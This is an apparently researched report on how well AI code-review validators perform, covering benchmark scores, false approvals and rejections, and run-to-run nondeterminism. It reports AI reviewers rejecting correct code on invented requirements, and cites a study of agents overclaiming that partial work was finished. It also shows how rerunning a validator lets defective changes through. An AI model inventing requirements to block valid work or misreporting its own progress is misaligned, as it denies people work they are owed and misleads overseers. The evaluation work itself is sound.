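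An agent that could explore the repository did no better on average than a simple prompt with the diff, with an F1 of about 12.5% for both. OpenAI's reviewer did benefit from wider access, but engineers judged its comments on their merits, whereas Zeng and colleagues checked whether comments matched what a human reviewer had asked for. Reading more code won't show an agent which improvement a particular reviewer wanted. PR-Review did find more of the problems that affect behaviour, with a recall of 40.7% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, and Zeng and colleagues raised F1 substantially by merging several reviews of the same change, so the scores don't show how well current models review or the best results the older ones can achieve.

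Li and colleagues compared OpenCodeReview with the review functions of Claude Code and Codex on AACR-Bench, which has 200 pull requests and 1,505 known problems. Precision and recall were as follows:

| Model | OpenCodeReview: precision | OpenCodeReview: recall | Other tool | Other tool: precision | Other tool: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.9% | 20.0% | Claude Code | 7.2% | 28.9% |
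| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% | 18.3% | Claude Code | 8.2% | 23.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.9% | 15.7% | Claude Code | 8.4% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.6% | 12.7% | Claude Code | 8.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.8% | 11.7% | Claude Code | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 15.5% | Codex | 27.8% | 4.9% |

OpenCodeReview had the higher F1 with every model, but Claude Code always found more of the known problems. With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code matched 435 known problems and OpenCodeReview matched 301. Claude Code made 5,980 comments, about 30 per pull request, while OpenCodeReview made 889. (Li and colleagues give 4,580 in their text, but only the 5,980 in their table fits the precision they report.) Claude Code therefore made about 38 additional comments for each additional known problem it found. If a person needs ten minutes to check a comment, as in the earlier example, checking those 38 comments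 would take more than six hours.

OpenCodeReview would still lead Claude Code if recall counted twice as much as precision, with an F2 of about 22% against 18%, but Claude Code would move just ahead if recall counted three times as much (β = 3). A team that filters the comments with another program might reasonably want Claude Code's longer list. Codex, at the opposite extreme, makes few comments with reasonable precision, which fits OpenAI's stated preference for fewer false alarms. Alibaba released both OpenCodeReview and AACR-Bench, so an independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the exact margins.

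The table also shows how F1 can mislead someone choosing a model. When Li and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the newer Opus 4.8 in OpenCodeReview, comments fell from 889 to 465. Precision rose a little, recall fell a lot, and F1 dropped from 25.1% to 17.9%. But the newer model may only have a higher threshold for commenting, which a team could try to lower with instructions.

Kumar and colleagues found the same effect when they compared models of different sizes in June 2026. They gave five models 100 small changes with planted bugs and the 50 real bug-fix pull requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had a slightly higher F1 than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.365 against 0.343) at less than a third of the cost. Haiku reported more findings and so had higher recall (29% against 25%), while Sonnet's findings were more often right (56% against 49%). The paper's title, *Bigger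 Isn't Always Better*, fits the plain F1 result, but Sonnet scored higher on a version of F1 that counts a critical problem four times as much as a medium one, which is the score a team worried about serious bugs would choose.

Haiku's advantage in recall held up on other data. On a benchmark from the company Martian, with 50 real pull requests and 136 problems selected by people, Haiku found 41% of the known problems and Sonnet found 22%, at similar precision. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences in the paper deserve less weight, partly because one table shows a lower recall for two models' combined findings than for one of those models alone, which is impossible if the findings were actually combined.

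Small planted bugs are easier to find than most real ones, but the evidence does not show that they are twelve times easier. Kumar and colleagues also conclude that tests with planted bugs exaggerate ability by up to twelve times, because Haiku's F1 was 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests. But the same model had an F1 of 0.364 on Martian's pull requests, which are also real. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from the automatically extracted list, which counts tidying edits as bugs. The size of the changes also matters, because the planted ones had a median of 5 lines and the real ones 117.

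Some planted bugs are hard to find, too. Four of the five models found none of the performance bugs in the test, such as code that queries a database once for every item in a list instead of once for all of them. Whether that pattern matters depends on how much data the program handles, which a diff rarely shows.

### Why scores from different benchmarks can't be compared

A precision of 17% on SWR-Bench and an F1 of 60.1% on Qodo's benchmark don't show that one tool is better than the other. The benchmarks differ too much in what they count, starting with how many known problems there are to find. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* describes a further one, CodeReviewBench, which is included here:

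| Benchmark | Changes | Known problems per change | Source of the known problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWR-Bench | 1,000, half of them clean | 0.95 | Changes that human reviewers asked for |
| Martian | 50 | 2.7 | Comments that people selected |
| CodeReviewBench | 30 | 3.2 | Confirmed bugs |
| Qodo | 100 | 5.8 | Issues that a model planted |
| AACR-Bench | 200 | 7.5 | AI-assisted list that engineers checked |

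A reviewer that makes five separate comments on every change can't exceed 19% precision on SWR-Bench, however good its comments are, because the benchmark has fewer than one known problem per change on average. On AACR-Bench, the average change has more than five known problems, so all five comments could match.

Including clean changes in a benchmark has a similar effect. PR-Review's 1.10 false alarms per change add up to about 1,100 across SWR-Bench. If half of them fell on clean changes, dropping those changes would raise PR-Review's precision from 17% to about 29% without any improvement in the reviewer.

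A reviewer can get very different scores on the same code. As DeepSource points out, the vendor Greptile reported that its reviewer caught 82% of the bugs in its own test. Augment Code, a competitor, later tested Greptile's reviewer on the same five repositories and got a score of 45%. With 50 bugs, an 82% score is consistent with a true rate of about 69% to 90%, so chance alone can't explain the fall to 45%. The two companies may have used different lists of known problems, matching rules, settings or versions of the tool. Each had a commercial reason to make choices that suited its own product, and we can't tell from either result what a neutral tester would have found.

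Agreement among several leaderboards may also be weaker evidence than it appears. Qodo notes that the tests from Greptile, Augment and Martian all derive from the same collection of 50 pull requests. A reviewer that happens to suit those 50 will do well on all three tests.

Comparisons between reviewers are much more reliable within one benchmark, where every reviewer gets the same code changes and the same judge scores its findings against the same list of known defects. Even then, the ranking may not hold on another codebase. All these benchmarks use public code, and a model may have seen some of it in training, possibly along with the later fixes. It would not have that advantage on a company's private code.

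### Models of autumn 2026

The most detailed recent results come from GitHub's tests of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on ReviewBench, reported in Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). At a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of the critical bugs, and the two models together caught 66.2%. Together, the models still missed about a third of the known critical bugs.

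These figures are far above the recall on SWR-Bench, probably in part because the models are stronger. But the figures cover only critical bugs, which are more likely to stand out than code that needs reorganising, and the reference set includes findings by AI models. GitHub also used ReviewBench to develop the product, so the 219 pull requests no longer test it on unfamiliar code. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. In live use, GitHub found that 75% of the comments from Copilot's middle tier, which combines several reviewers, pointed to real issues. That precision comes from different pull requests, so it can't be combined with the 61.3% or 66.2% recall to calculate an F1.

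Other recent evidence is thinner. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 4% more labelled bugs in an early evaluation at CodeRabbit. A gain of that size matters less than many of the choices described above, such as whether a matching rule requires the right line. In November, GitHub said that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol outperformed their predecessors in its initial code review tests, but Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot* gives no scores for either.

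## Approve or reject: the two ways a verdict can be wrong

Precision and recall describe a validator's findings. A team that uses the validator as a gate, sending approved changes on and rejected ones back, also needs two error rates for the validator's verdicts. The false approval rate is the share of defective changes that the validator approves. The false rejection rate is the share of sound changes that it rejects.

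### What a verdict is worth

In a hypothetical example, a team's coding agent submits 1,000 changes, 200 of them defective. The validator approves 20% of the defective changes (its false approval rate) and rejects 15% of the sound ones (its false rejection rate).

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Approved | 40 | 680 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

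Of the 280 rejected changes, 160 (57%) are defective, so a rejection is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Of the 720 approved changes, 40 (5.6%) are defective, compared with 20% of all the changes the agent submitted.

Now suppose the coding agent improves and only 50 of its 1,000 changes are defective, while the validator's two error rates stay the same. The validator rejects 40 of the defective changes and about 143 of the 950 sound ones. Only 22% of its rejections are now right, down from more than half, and 1.2% of the changes it approves are defective. Developers may well conclude, wrongly, that the validator has got worse and start to ignore it.

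The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds that a rejected change is defective = odds before review × (share of defective changes rejected ÷ share of sound changes rejected)

In this example, a rejection multiplies the odds that a change is defective by 80/15, or about 5.3, regardless of the coding agent's defect rate. Odds of 1 to 4 (200 defective changes, 800 sound) become 4 to 3, and odds of 1 to 19 become about 1 to 3.6. For half of the rejections to be right at the lower defect rate, the validator would have to reject only about 4% of sound changes instead of 15%.

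Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The validator gives the right verdict on 84% of changes in the first case and 85% in the second. A program that approved everything would be right on 80% and 95%, respectively.

The calculation assumes that the remaining 50 defects are as easy to spot as the original 200. If the mistakes that the better coding agent avoids are mostly obvious ones, the validator's false approval rate will rise too.

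Researchers use "false positive" in opposite ways. In some papers it means that the model approved a defective program, and in others it means that the model rejected a correct one. All the rates below are therefore converted to false approvals and false rejections.

### Correct code that reviewers reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models more than 700 short Python tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task came with a correct program and a faulty one. The models saw the description and one program, and had to decide without running any code whether the program met the description. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked the model to explain any rejection and then fix the code.

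GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct MBPP programs when it gave only a verdict, 74% when it also had to explain, and 88% when it had to explain and fix. Its false approvals fell from 3.7% to almost none. Compared with asking only for a verdict, asking for an explanation and a fix prevented about 19 false approvals but added 267 false rejections.

The third prompt raised the false rejection rate for every model on every benchmark, though often by much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate on HumanEval, for example, rose from 26% to 36%. Asking only for an explanation had no consistent effect, and Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer correct programs when asked for one. Asking for a fix may lead a model to assume the code is wrong.

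Jin and Chen also classified the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. In 48%, the validator claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. Another 14% cited requirements that weren't in the description, 13% claimed errors at boundaries such as the last item of a list, and 12% misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a validator to ignore style would prevent few false rejections. A team would do better to require each rejection to quote the requirement that the code breaks and give an input on which it fails.

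### Running the proposed fix

A reviewer that rejects a program and supplies a fix has made a claim that a computer can test. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests, plus extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description. The results determine the final verdict:

| Original | Proposed fix | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Approve, because the fix was unnecessary |
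| Passes | Fails | Approve, because the fix would break working code |
| Fails | Passes | Reject, because the fix corrects a real fault |
| Fails | Fails | Go back to the benchmark's own tests and ask the model again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, reject |

Averaged over the five models, the error rates before and after filtering were:

| Benchmark | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
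| HumanEval | 3.7% → 4.6% | 54.8% → 16.3% |
| MBPP | 4.4% → 4.5% | 69.0% → 28.9% |
| QuixBugs | 14.5% → 16.5% | 51.0% → 24.0% |

The filter removed more than half of the false rejections on each benchmark, with a small rise in false approvals. It only turns rejections into approvals, so it can't reduce false approvals. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash's false approval rate fell on two of the benchmarks, so the "before" and "after" figures probably come from separate runs of the models, which makes differences of a point or two unreliable.

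A bigger problem is that the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, which largely define what counts as correct. A team with tests that good could run them instead of relying on the model's verdict, but real tests are weaker. In the /safedir example, suppose a validator rejects the function because of the /safedir_old hole and proposes the right fix. The original and the fix both pass the coding agent's two tests. Unless one of the extra tests covers a directory with a similar name, the filter will overrule the correct rejection and approve an unsafe function.

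Tests can also be too strict. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examines tests that a language model wrote for 30 programming tasks, using GPT-6 Astra to judge which solutions were correct. The first versions of the tests rejected 68% of the correct solutions from one coding model and 81% of those from another, often because they checked for details of the reference solution that the task didn't require. Loosening the tests cut those rates by 34 and 32 percentage points, but raised the false approval rates by 16 and 18 points. If the invented team's rates changed as they did for the first model, the team would have 272 fewer false rejections and about 32 more false approvals. That would be an improvement only if a false approval does less harm than about eight false rejections.

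### Reasoning before the verdict

Not all newer models reject so much correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, each with a correct and a faulty version of the same design. Simulation confirmed which was which, and 97 of the faulty versions were real mistakes by code-writing models. The reviewing models saw the specification and one version at a time, and couldn't run a simulation.

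The twelve models together rejected correct modules 325 times and approved faulty ones 59 times, and Llama 3.3 70B alone was responsible for 30 of those 59. By default, the models had to give the verdict first and the reason afterwards. Mahmud then reversed the order and told them to trace the circuit's behaviour before deciding:

| Reviewer | False approvals: verdict first → reason first | False rejections: verdict first → reason first |
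|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% → 1.8% | 1.8% → 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% → 0.0% | 5.3% → 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% → 0.0% | 13.2% → 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% → 3.5% | 28.9% → 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% → 3.5% | 38.6% → 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% → 14.0% | 53.5% → 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% → 8.8% | 58.8% → 19.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% → 36.0% | 41.2% → 28.9% |

Reasoning before giving a verdict helped the weaker reviewers most, but GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 also approved more faulty modules when they did so. Only Gemma 4 greatly reduced one type of error without increasing the other. The strongest models' error counts changed by one or two modules.

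In a further test on three of the models, Mahmud measured the effect of putting the reason before the verdict separately from the effect of telling the model to trace the behaviour. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by about 8 points on average, and adding the instruction to trace brought the gain to 13 points. Telling a model to trace the behaviour after giving its verdict didn't help on average. In one case, Gemma 4 approved a circuit that was supposed to compute the logical function XNOR, then explained that the circuit computed XOR and was faulty. Jin and Chen's prompts also asked for the verdict first, which may help explain their result, since the explanation came too late to correct the verdict.

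Models rejected correct hardware for reasons similar to those they gave for rejecting correct Python. They misapplied the rules of the language, invented requirements about timing or resets, and objected to legal constructs. A model that objects this often will also reject some faulty modules for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed a legal construct and didn't mention the reset. Across all twelve models, 94% of correct rejections named the real defect, but only 56% of Llama 3.3's did.

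The benchmark's results also depend on the kind of mistake in the code. On 42 designs that had both a real mistake and an artificial one, made by changing a single operator or value, the models approved 5.6% of the real mistakes and 1.8% of the artificial ones. Many of Jin and Chen's faulty programs contained planted bugs, so their models might have approved faulty programs more often if the errors had been natural. Incorrect labels can also inflate the number of false approvals. Mahmud removed six further pairs because the "faulty" version failed only through quirks of the simulator. Those six had accounted for half of all apparent false approvals.

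Half of the modules in RTLReviewBench are faulty, so a rejection is more likely to be right there than it would be in daily use. When GPT-5.4 gave its verdict first, 77% of its rejections were right. At the same error rates, that share would fall to about 45% if one change in five were defective, and to about 15% if one in twenty were.

### Defective patches that reviewers approve

The studies so far used small, self-contained programs. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested verification in whole repositories. They took 200 patches that a coding agent had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, half of them correct, and asked a model whether each would produce the same test results as the known correct patch. The model could read the tests but not run them. Its accuracy depended on how it worked:

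| Way of verifying | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the issue and the two patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the full text of the modified files as well | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Exploring the repository and reasoning freely | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploring the repository and filling in a structured argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

In the structured argument, the model has to write down what each patch changes and trace each test through the code before drawing a conclusion. One pair of Django patches concerned two-digit years. When the model reasoned freely, it assumed that a call to `format` meant Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. When it had to trace the call, it found that the file defined its own `format`, which expects a date and fails when it gets a number. Exploring the repository without this structure didn't improve Opus's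 accuracy. The structured argument took about twice as many steps.

An accuracy of 93% means 14 wrong verdicts out of 200, but Ugare and Chandra don't say how many of these were false approvals. If all 14 were false approvals, a validator with the same error rates would let through 28 of the invented team's 200 defective changes and reject no sound ones. If all 14 were false rejections, it would catch every defect but send back 112 sound changes.

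Another of their experiments does separate the two kinds of error. It used 170 pairs of patches, chosen to be difficult, in which either both patches passed the tests or only one did. Calling two patches equivalent when only one passes is like approving a defective change. By that reading, structured reasoning cut Opus's false rejections from 22% to 7%, but its false approvals only from 21% to 17%. Some of the remaining errors occurred because the model didn't follow every path through the code, or noticed a difference but dismissed it as irrelevant.

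These evaluations were easier than ordinary review in that the model had a correct patch for comparison. They also counted a patch as correct if it passed the code's tests, which is often not enough. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined 115 patches that Google's repair agent had written for 48 bugs. Every patch made the originally failing test pass. Three engineers checked each one against a rubric, a written list of what a valid fix for that bug must do, and discussed their disagreements. They judged 71 of the patches (62%) invalid.

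Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same rubrics, approved 22 of the 71 invalid patches (31%) and rejected 3 of the 44 valid ones (7%). Its errors were mostly wrong approvals, while the models in the first two studies mostly rejected valid code. Of its 25 mistakes, 10 came from overlooking a requirement in the rubric, 9 from a different view of unnecessary edits, and 6 from unclear rubrics.

Many of the patches the model misjudged were also hard for the engineers. Of the model's 22 false approvals, 14 were among the 34 patches the engineers had initially disagreed about. On the 81 patches where the engineers had initially agreed, the model approved 8 of 46 invalid patches (17%) and rejected 2 of 35 valid ones (6%). In an earlier trial without a shared rubric, agreement among three engineers was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.31). Some of the model's "errors" are therefore defensible opinions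 about what makes a good fix.

The rubric strongly affected which mistakes the model made. A model drafted each rubric from the bug report and the correct patch, and engineers then revised it. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Shi and colleagues report:

| What the judge received | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The correct patch, without a rubric | 29 of 71 (41%) | 7 of 44 (16%) |
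| The draft rubric | 19 of 71 (27%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |
| The revised rubric | 22 of 71 (31%) | 3 of 44 (7%) |

The drafts contained needless requirements, such as keeping changes minimal, and sometimes required patches to match details of the known fix. Removing these requirements mostly prevented false rejections and didn't reduce false approvals. Precision, the share of approved patches that are valid, still rose in Shi and colleagues' results because the model approved many more valid patches.

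The same study shows why a team shouldn't read its defect rate straight from its validator's rejection rate. From a larger pool of 504 patches that passed their tests, the model rejected 219, or 43%. If it made errors at the same rates as on the 115 patches, the true share of invalid patches was higher:

share invalid = (rejection rate − false rejection rate) ÷ (1 − false approval rate − false rejection rate) = (0.435 − 0.068) ÷ (1 − 0.310 − 0.068) = 59%

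This is an estimate, since the 115 patches included at most three per bug, but it is close to the 62% the engineers found.

### Why the main error changes with the setting

A validator that rejects too much correct Python and one that approves too many invalid patches could be the same model. The studies gave their reviewers different code, different evidence and different definitions of a defect:

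| Study and reviewer | Material | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen: GPT-4o, explaining and fixing | Short functions from HumanEval | 0% | 73% |
| Mahmud: GPT-5.4, verdict first | Single hardware modules | 4% | 29% |
| Ugare and Chandra: Opus 4.5, structured | Difficult pairs of patches, with tests to read | 17% | 7% |
| Shi and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro, revised rubric | Patches that had passed a test | 31% | 7% |

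One reason for the difference is that tests had already removed the easy defects from Google's patches. Suppose that 150 of the invented team's 200 defects are obvious and 50 are subtle, and that the validator rejects 95% of the obvious ones and 35% of the subtle ones. It then rejects 160 in total, the original 80%. If the team first adds tests that stop all the obvious defects, the validator sees only the subtle ones, and its false approval rate rises from 20% to 65%. The workflow has still improved, because about 33 defective changes get through instead of 40. But a team that measured its validator on untested code would badly overestimate the share of the remaining defects it catches.

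The definition of a defect also matters. Jin and Chen's faulty programs failed to do what the description asked. At Google, a patch could stop the error and still be invalid because it hid the symptom or put the fix in the wrong place. A reviewer can't find such problems just by checking whether the code works. However, the revised rubrics specified exactly what the model should require, so it had less reason to invent requirements, a common cause of false rejections in the other studies.

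Missing code is particularly hard to judge. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a Django patch that left out a required behaviour. A reviewer that saw only the patch missed the omission. Given additional material but no test result, the reviewer rejected the patch on a suspicion that also led it to reject correct patches. Given the result of a test that someone else had run, it rejected the faulty patch because the test had failed, and it accepted all the correct patches in the study's main set.

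The study also tested a sequence of checks in which a weak model judged only the patches that the earlier stages couldn't decide. On new examples, the sequence wrongly rejected 84% of the acceptable patches on which it reached a verdict. Of these 21 wrong rejections, 19 came from the weak model. The generated tests were more reliable. When a test failed on the original code, as it should, and still failed after the patch, rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time. A passing test was weaker evidence that a patch was correct.

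## When the same change gets a different verdict on a second run

The error rates above come mostly from single verdicts, which a second run may not repeat. The flip rate is the share of code changes that get a different verdict when the same validator reviews them again, unmodified. It matters most where developers can rerun the validator themselves, because they can keep rerunning it until an unstable rejection becomes an approval.

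### Why two runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called a decoder picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. If "reject" has a probability of 80% and "approve" 20%, the validator will reject the change in about four runs out of five. But chance usually affects the result before the model reaches the verdict, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a small difference in one token can lead to a different search or tool call, and then to a different result. For example, a validator reviewing the /safedir function may think of directories with similar names if it starts with the path check, but may never consider them if it starts with the error messages.

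Developers can stop this sampling by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The decoder then always picks the most probable token, but runs can still differ because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

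In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published work that traced most of the variation at temperature zero to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the programs that do the arithmetic split long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding differs too. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. A validator's verdict can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server. Moving to a different type of processor doesn't help. Services running on ordinary processors have the same problem, according to a Thinking Machines remark quoted by Willison (2025).

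In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. When the company switched to arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version of these routines cut the server's throughput by about 61.5%, and that the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may be why deterministic inference is still used mostly for debugging and verification. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the number and type of graphics processors, and the precision of the arithmetic, also changed models' answers without any sampling. A team that rents a model from a provider usually can't control the routines, batch size, hardware or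 precision.

A validator that explores the repository adds another source of variation because it chooses which files to open. If the code calling the /safedir function resolves symbolic links first, a run that opens that code won't flag them as a problem, while a run that doesn't open it may reject the change. Two runs can also make the same request and get different results, for example because a tool times out or a web page has changed. Validators that keep notes about a repository, as Sentry's does, may start the second run with different notes.

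When an agent's work on a long review no longer fits in the context window, many systems replace the earlier part with a model-written summary, which can differ between runs. If one summary records that a caller passes in unchecked input and the other leaves this out, the two runs judge the change on different evidence. Hydari and Iqbal treat such differences as a separate source of variation, since the model isn't really answering the same question twice.

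Finally, the provider may change the model. A model's name can be an alias for whichever version the provider currently offers, so the same request may reach a different model next month. Keeping the old version isn't always possible. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A new version can shift verdicts lastingly in one direction, whereas sampling and batching push them back and forth.

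### How much verdicts vary

*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) measured the variation on real pull requests with several of these causes removed. The tool it describes judges whether a pull request includes suitable evidence of testing. The tool uses an open model, Qwen3 32B, to answer three questions, such as whether a changed interface has an integration test. It uses a fixed rule for a fourth question, whether changed program logic has a unit test. Dautovi and Wu ran the model on their own server at temperature zero and scored 19 pull requests three times each with identical prompts.

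All three overall scores agreed for only 5 of the 19 pull requests, and for 10 they differed by at least a full point. Answers to individual questions changed in 56 of 228 comparisons between runs, or 25%. In a separate comparison, the rule's answer never changed, while the model's answers changed in 26% to 39% of cases, depending on the question. Since the prompt and model stayed the same and there was no sampling, batching is a likely cause. Dautovi and Wu didn't confirm this, because they considered processing requests one at a time too slow.

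The VeeReview results are weak evidence of how often a defect-finding validator would change its verdict, because the sample is small and the tool rates evidence of testing, not correctness. VeeReview also failed the accuracy test that Dautovi and Wu had set in advance, which required 80% agreement with human labels on every question. Its agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. The two people who labelled the pull requests barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.154), so the questions may be vague enough that anyone would answer them inconsistently.

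PRGuard, which looks for security vulnerabilities in pull requests, is closer to an ordinary validator. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the tool and reports two runs on 44 pull requests that each contained a known vulnerability. The verdict changed between runs in up to 25% of cases, but whether PRGuard identified the known vulnerability changed in only 6.8%. The gap may arise because PRGuard blocks a pull request if it finds evidence in the repository for every step of a suspected attack, but only comments if a step remains unproven. Two runs can therefore identify the same vulnerability but reach different verdicts because one found evidence that the other missed. In the first run with GPT-5.5, PRGuard identified the vulnerability in all 37 pull requests of one group but blocked only 26 of them.

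Flip rates vary widely in studies of AI judges outside code review. Ayyagari had models choose the better of two chatbot answers, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 0.13% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini's flip rate was about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at all, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight accounted for all its variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a higher average of 13.6% on a similar task, with rates above 20% on 28% of the questions.

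A narrower task can give steadier results. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 774 cases in which an agent had done only part of its work, and judged whether the agent had admitted this, not mentioned it or claimed to have finished. Over eight repeats, the verdicts were unanimous in 91.1% of cases. In most of the other cases, the verdicts differed on whether the agent had failed to mention the gap or denied it. Flip rates vary so much between models and tasks that a team can't take its validator's rate from someone else's study.

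### Findings that appear only once

A validator can reach the same verdict on two runs but report different findings. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten small JavaScript applications. It ran five configurations of Claude five times on each application, with the same code and instructions, for 250 runs in all. The reference set contained 44 vulnerabilities. The table counts each distinct finding once per configuration. The last word of a configuration's name is its effort setting.

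| Configuration | Reference findings reported at least once | Of these, in all five runs | Other findings | Of these, in only one run | Of these, in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 High | 26 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 35 | 26 | 36 | 17 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 36 | 29 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 36 | 29 | 54 | 25 | 5 |

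When a model reported a vulnerability from the reference set, it usually did so in every run (134 of 158, or 85%). Of the findings outside the set, half appeared in just one run and only 14% in all five. The configurations also differed greatly. Opus 4.6 reported little but repeated nearly all of it, whereas Sonnet 4.6 found more of the reference set but also reported many other issues that appeared in some runs and not others.

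Snyk has a commercial interest in this comparison. It employs all the authors and sells Snyk Code, the static analyser whose findings make up the reference set. Snyk Code's score of 100% means only that it reproduced its own findings, as Tal and colleagues acknowledge. At least one finding outside the reference set was probably a real vulnerability that Snyk Code had missed.

The scoring may also exaggerate the contrast between the two groups of findings. A model got credit for a reference finding if it named the right type of vulnerability, wherever it placed it in the code. But other findings counted as the same across runs only if the file and line matched too. A model that reported the same extra problem on line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next would appear to have made two findings that never recurred. Models can be inconsistent on real problems too. In five runs of one model on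 SWR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues found only 27 known problems that the model identified every time.

Even so, developers using Sonnet 4.6 Medium can get a noticeably different list of problems to check from run to run. This difference doesn't show up in the model's F1 score, which had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point across runs.

### Steady averages, unsteady items

Averages stay steady when changes in opposite directions cancel out. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, though it tested a coding agent rather than a validator. Its benchmark has 32 test sessions, each combining a programming scenario with a simulated user. Over five runs of the same agent, based on the model GLM-5.1, the overall quality score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94.

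The individual sessions were much less steady. Each one ended with automatic checks of the result, such as running the project's tests:

| Runs passed, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Half of the sessions passed in some runs and failed in others. Based on these counts, two runs would disagree on about 26% of the sessions on average. The overall score doesn't show this variation because it stays almost the same from run to run, but a developer with one particular task may see it pass in one run and fail in the next.

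A validator whose recall is 80% in every monthly report may be missing the same defects each time or different ones.

### Same recall, different reliability

Consider two extreme cases. In the first, the validator has an 80% chance of catching any defect, independently in each run. Two runs on a defective change then disagree if the first catches the defect and the second misses it, or the reverse, so the flip rate on defective changes is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. In the second case, the validator always catches 80% of defects and never catches the other 20%. Its flip rate is zero. Most validators probably lie in between, like the one in the middle row here:

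| Validator with 80% recall | Flip rate on defective changes | False approvals, one run | Up to two runs | Up to three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every defect in 80% of runs | 32% | 20% | 36% | 48.8% |
| Always catches 60% of defects, catches the rest in half of runs | 20% | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Always catches 80% of defects, never the rest | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last two columns show what happens if the author may rerun the validator after a rejection and keep the first approval. In the first case, a defective change stays out only if all three runs reject it. The probability of that is 0.8³, or 51.2%, so the other 48.8% of defective changes get through. In the third case, rerunning changes nothing, because the validator catches the same defects every time. For the invented team with 200 defective changes, about 98 would get through in the first case and 40 in the third.

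The effect of a single permitted rerun follows directly from the flip rate:

false approvals with one rerun allowed = false approvals in one run + ½ × flip rate on defective changes

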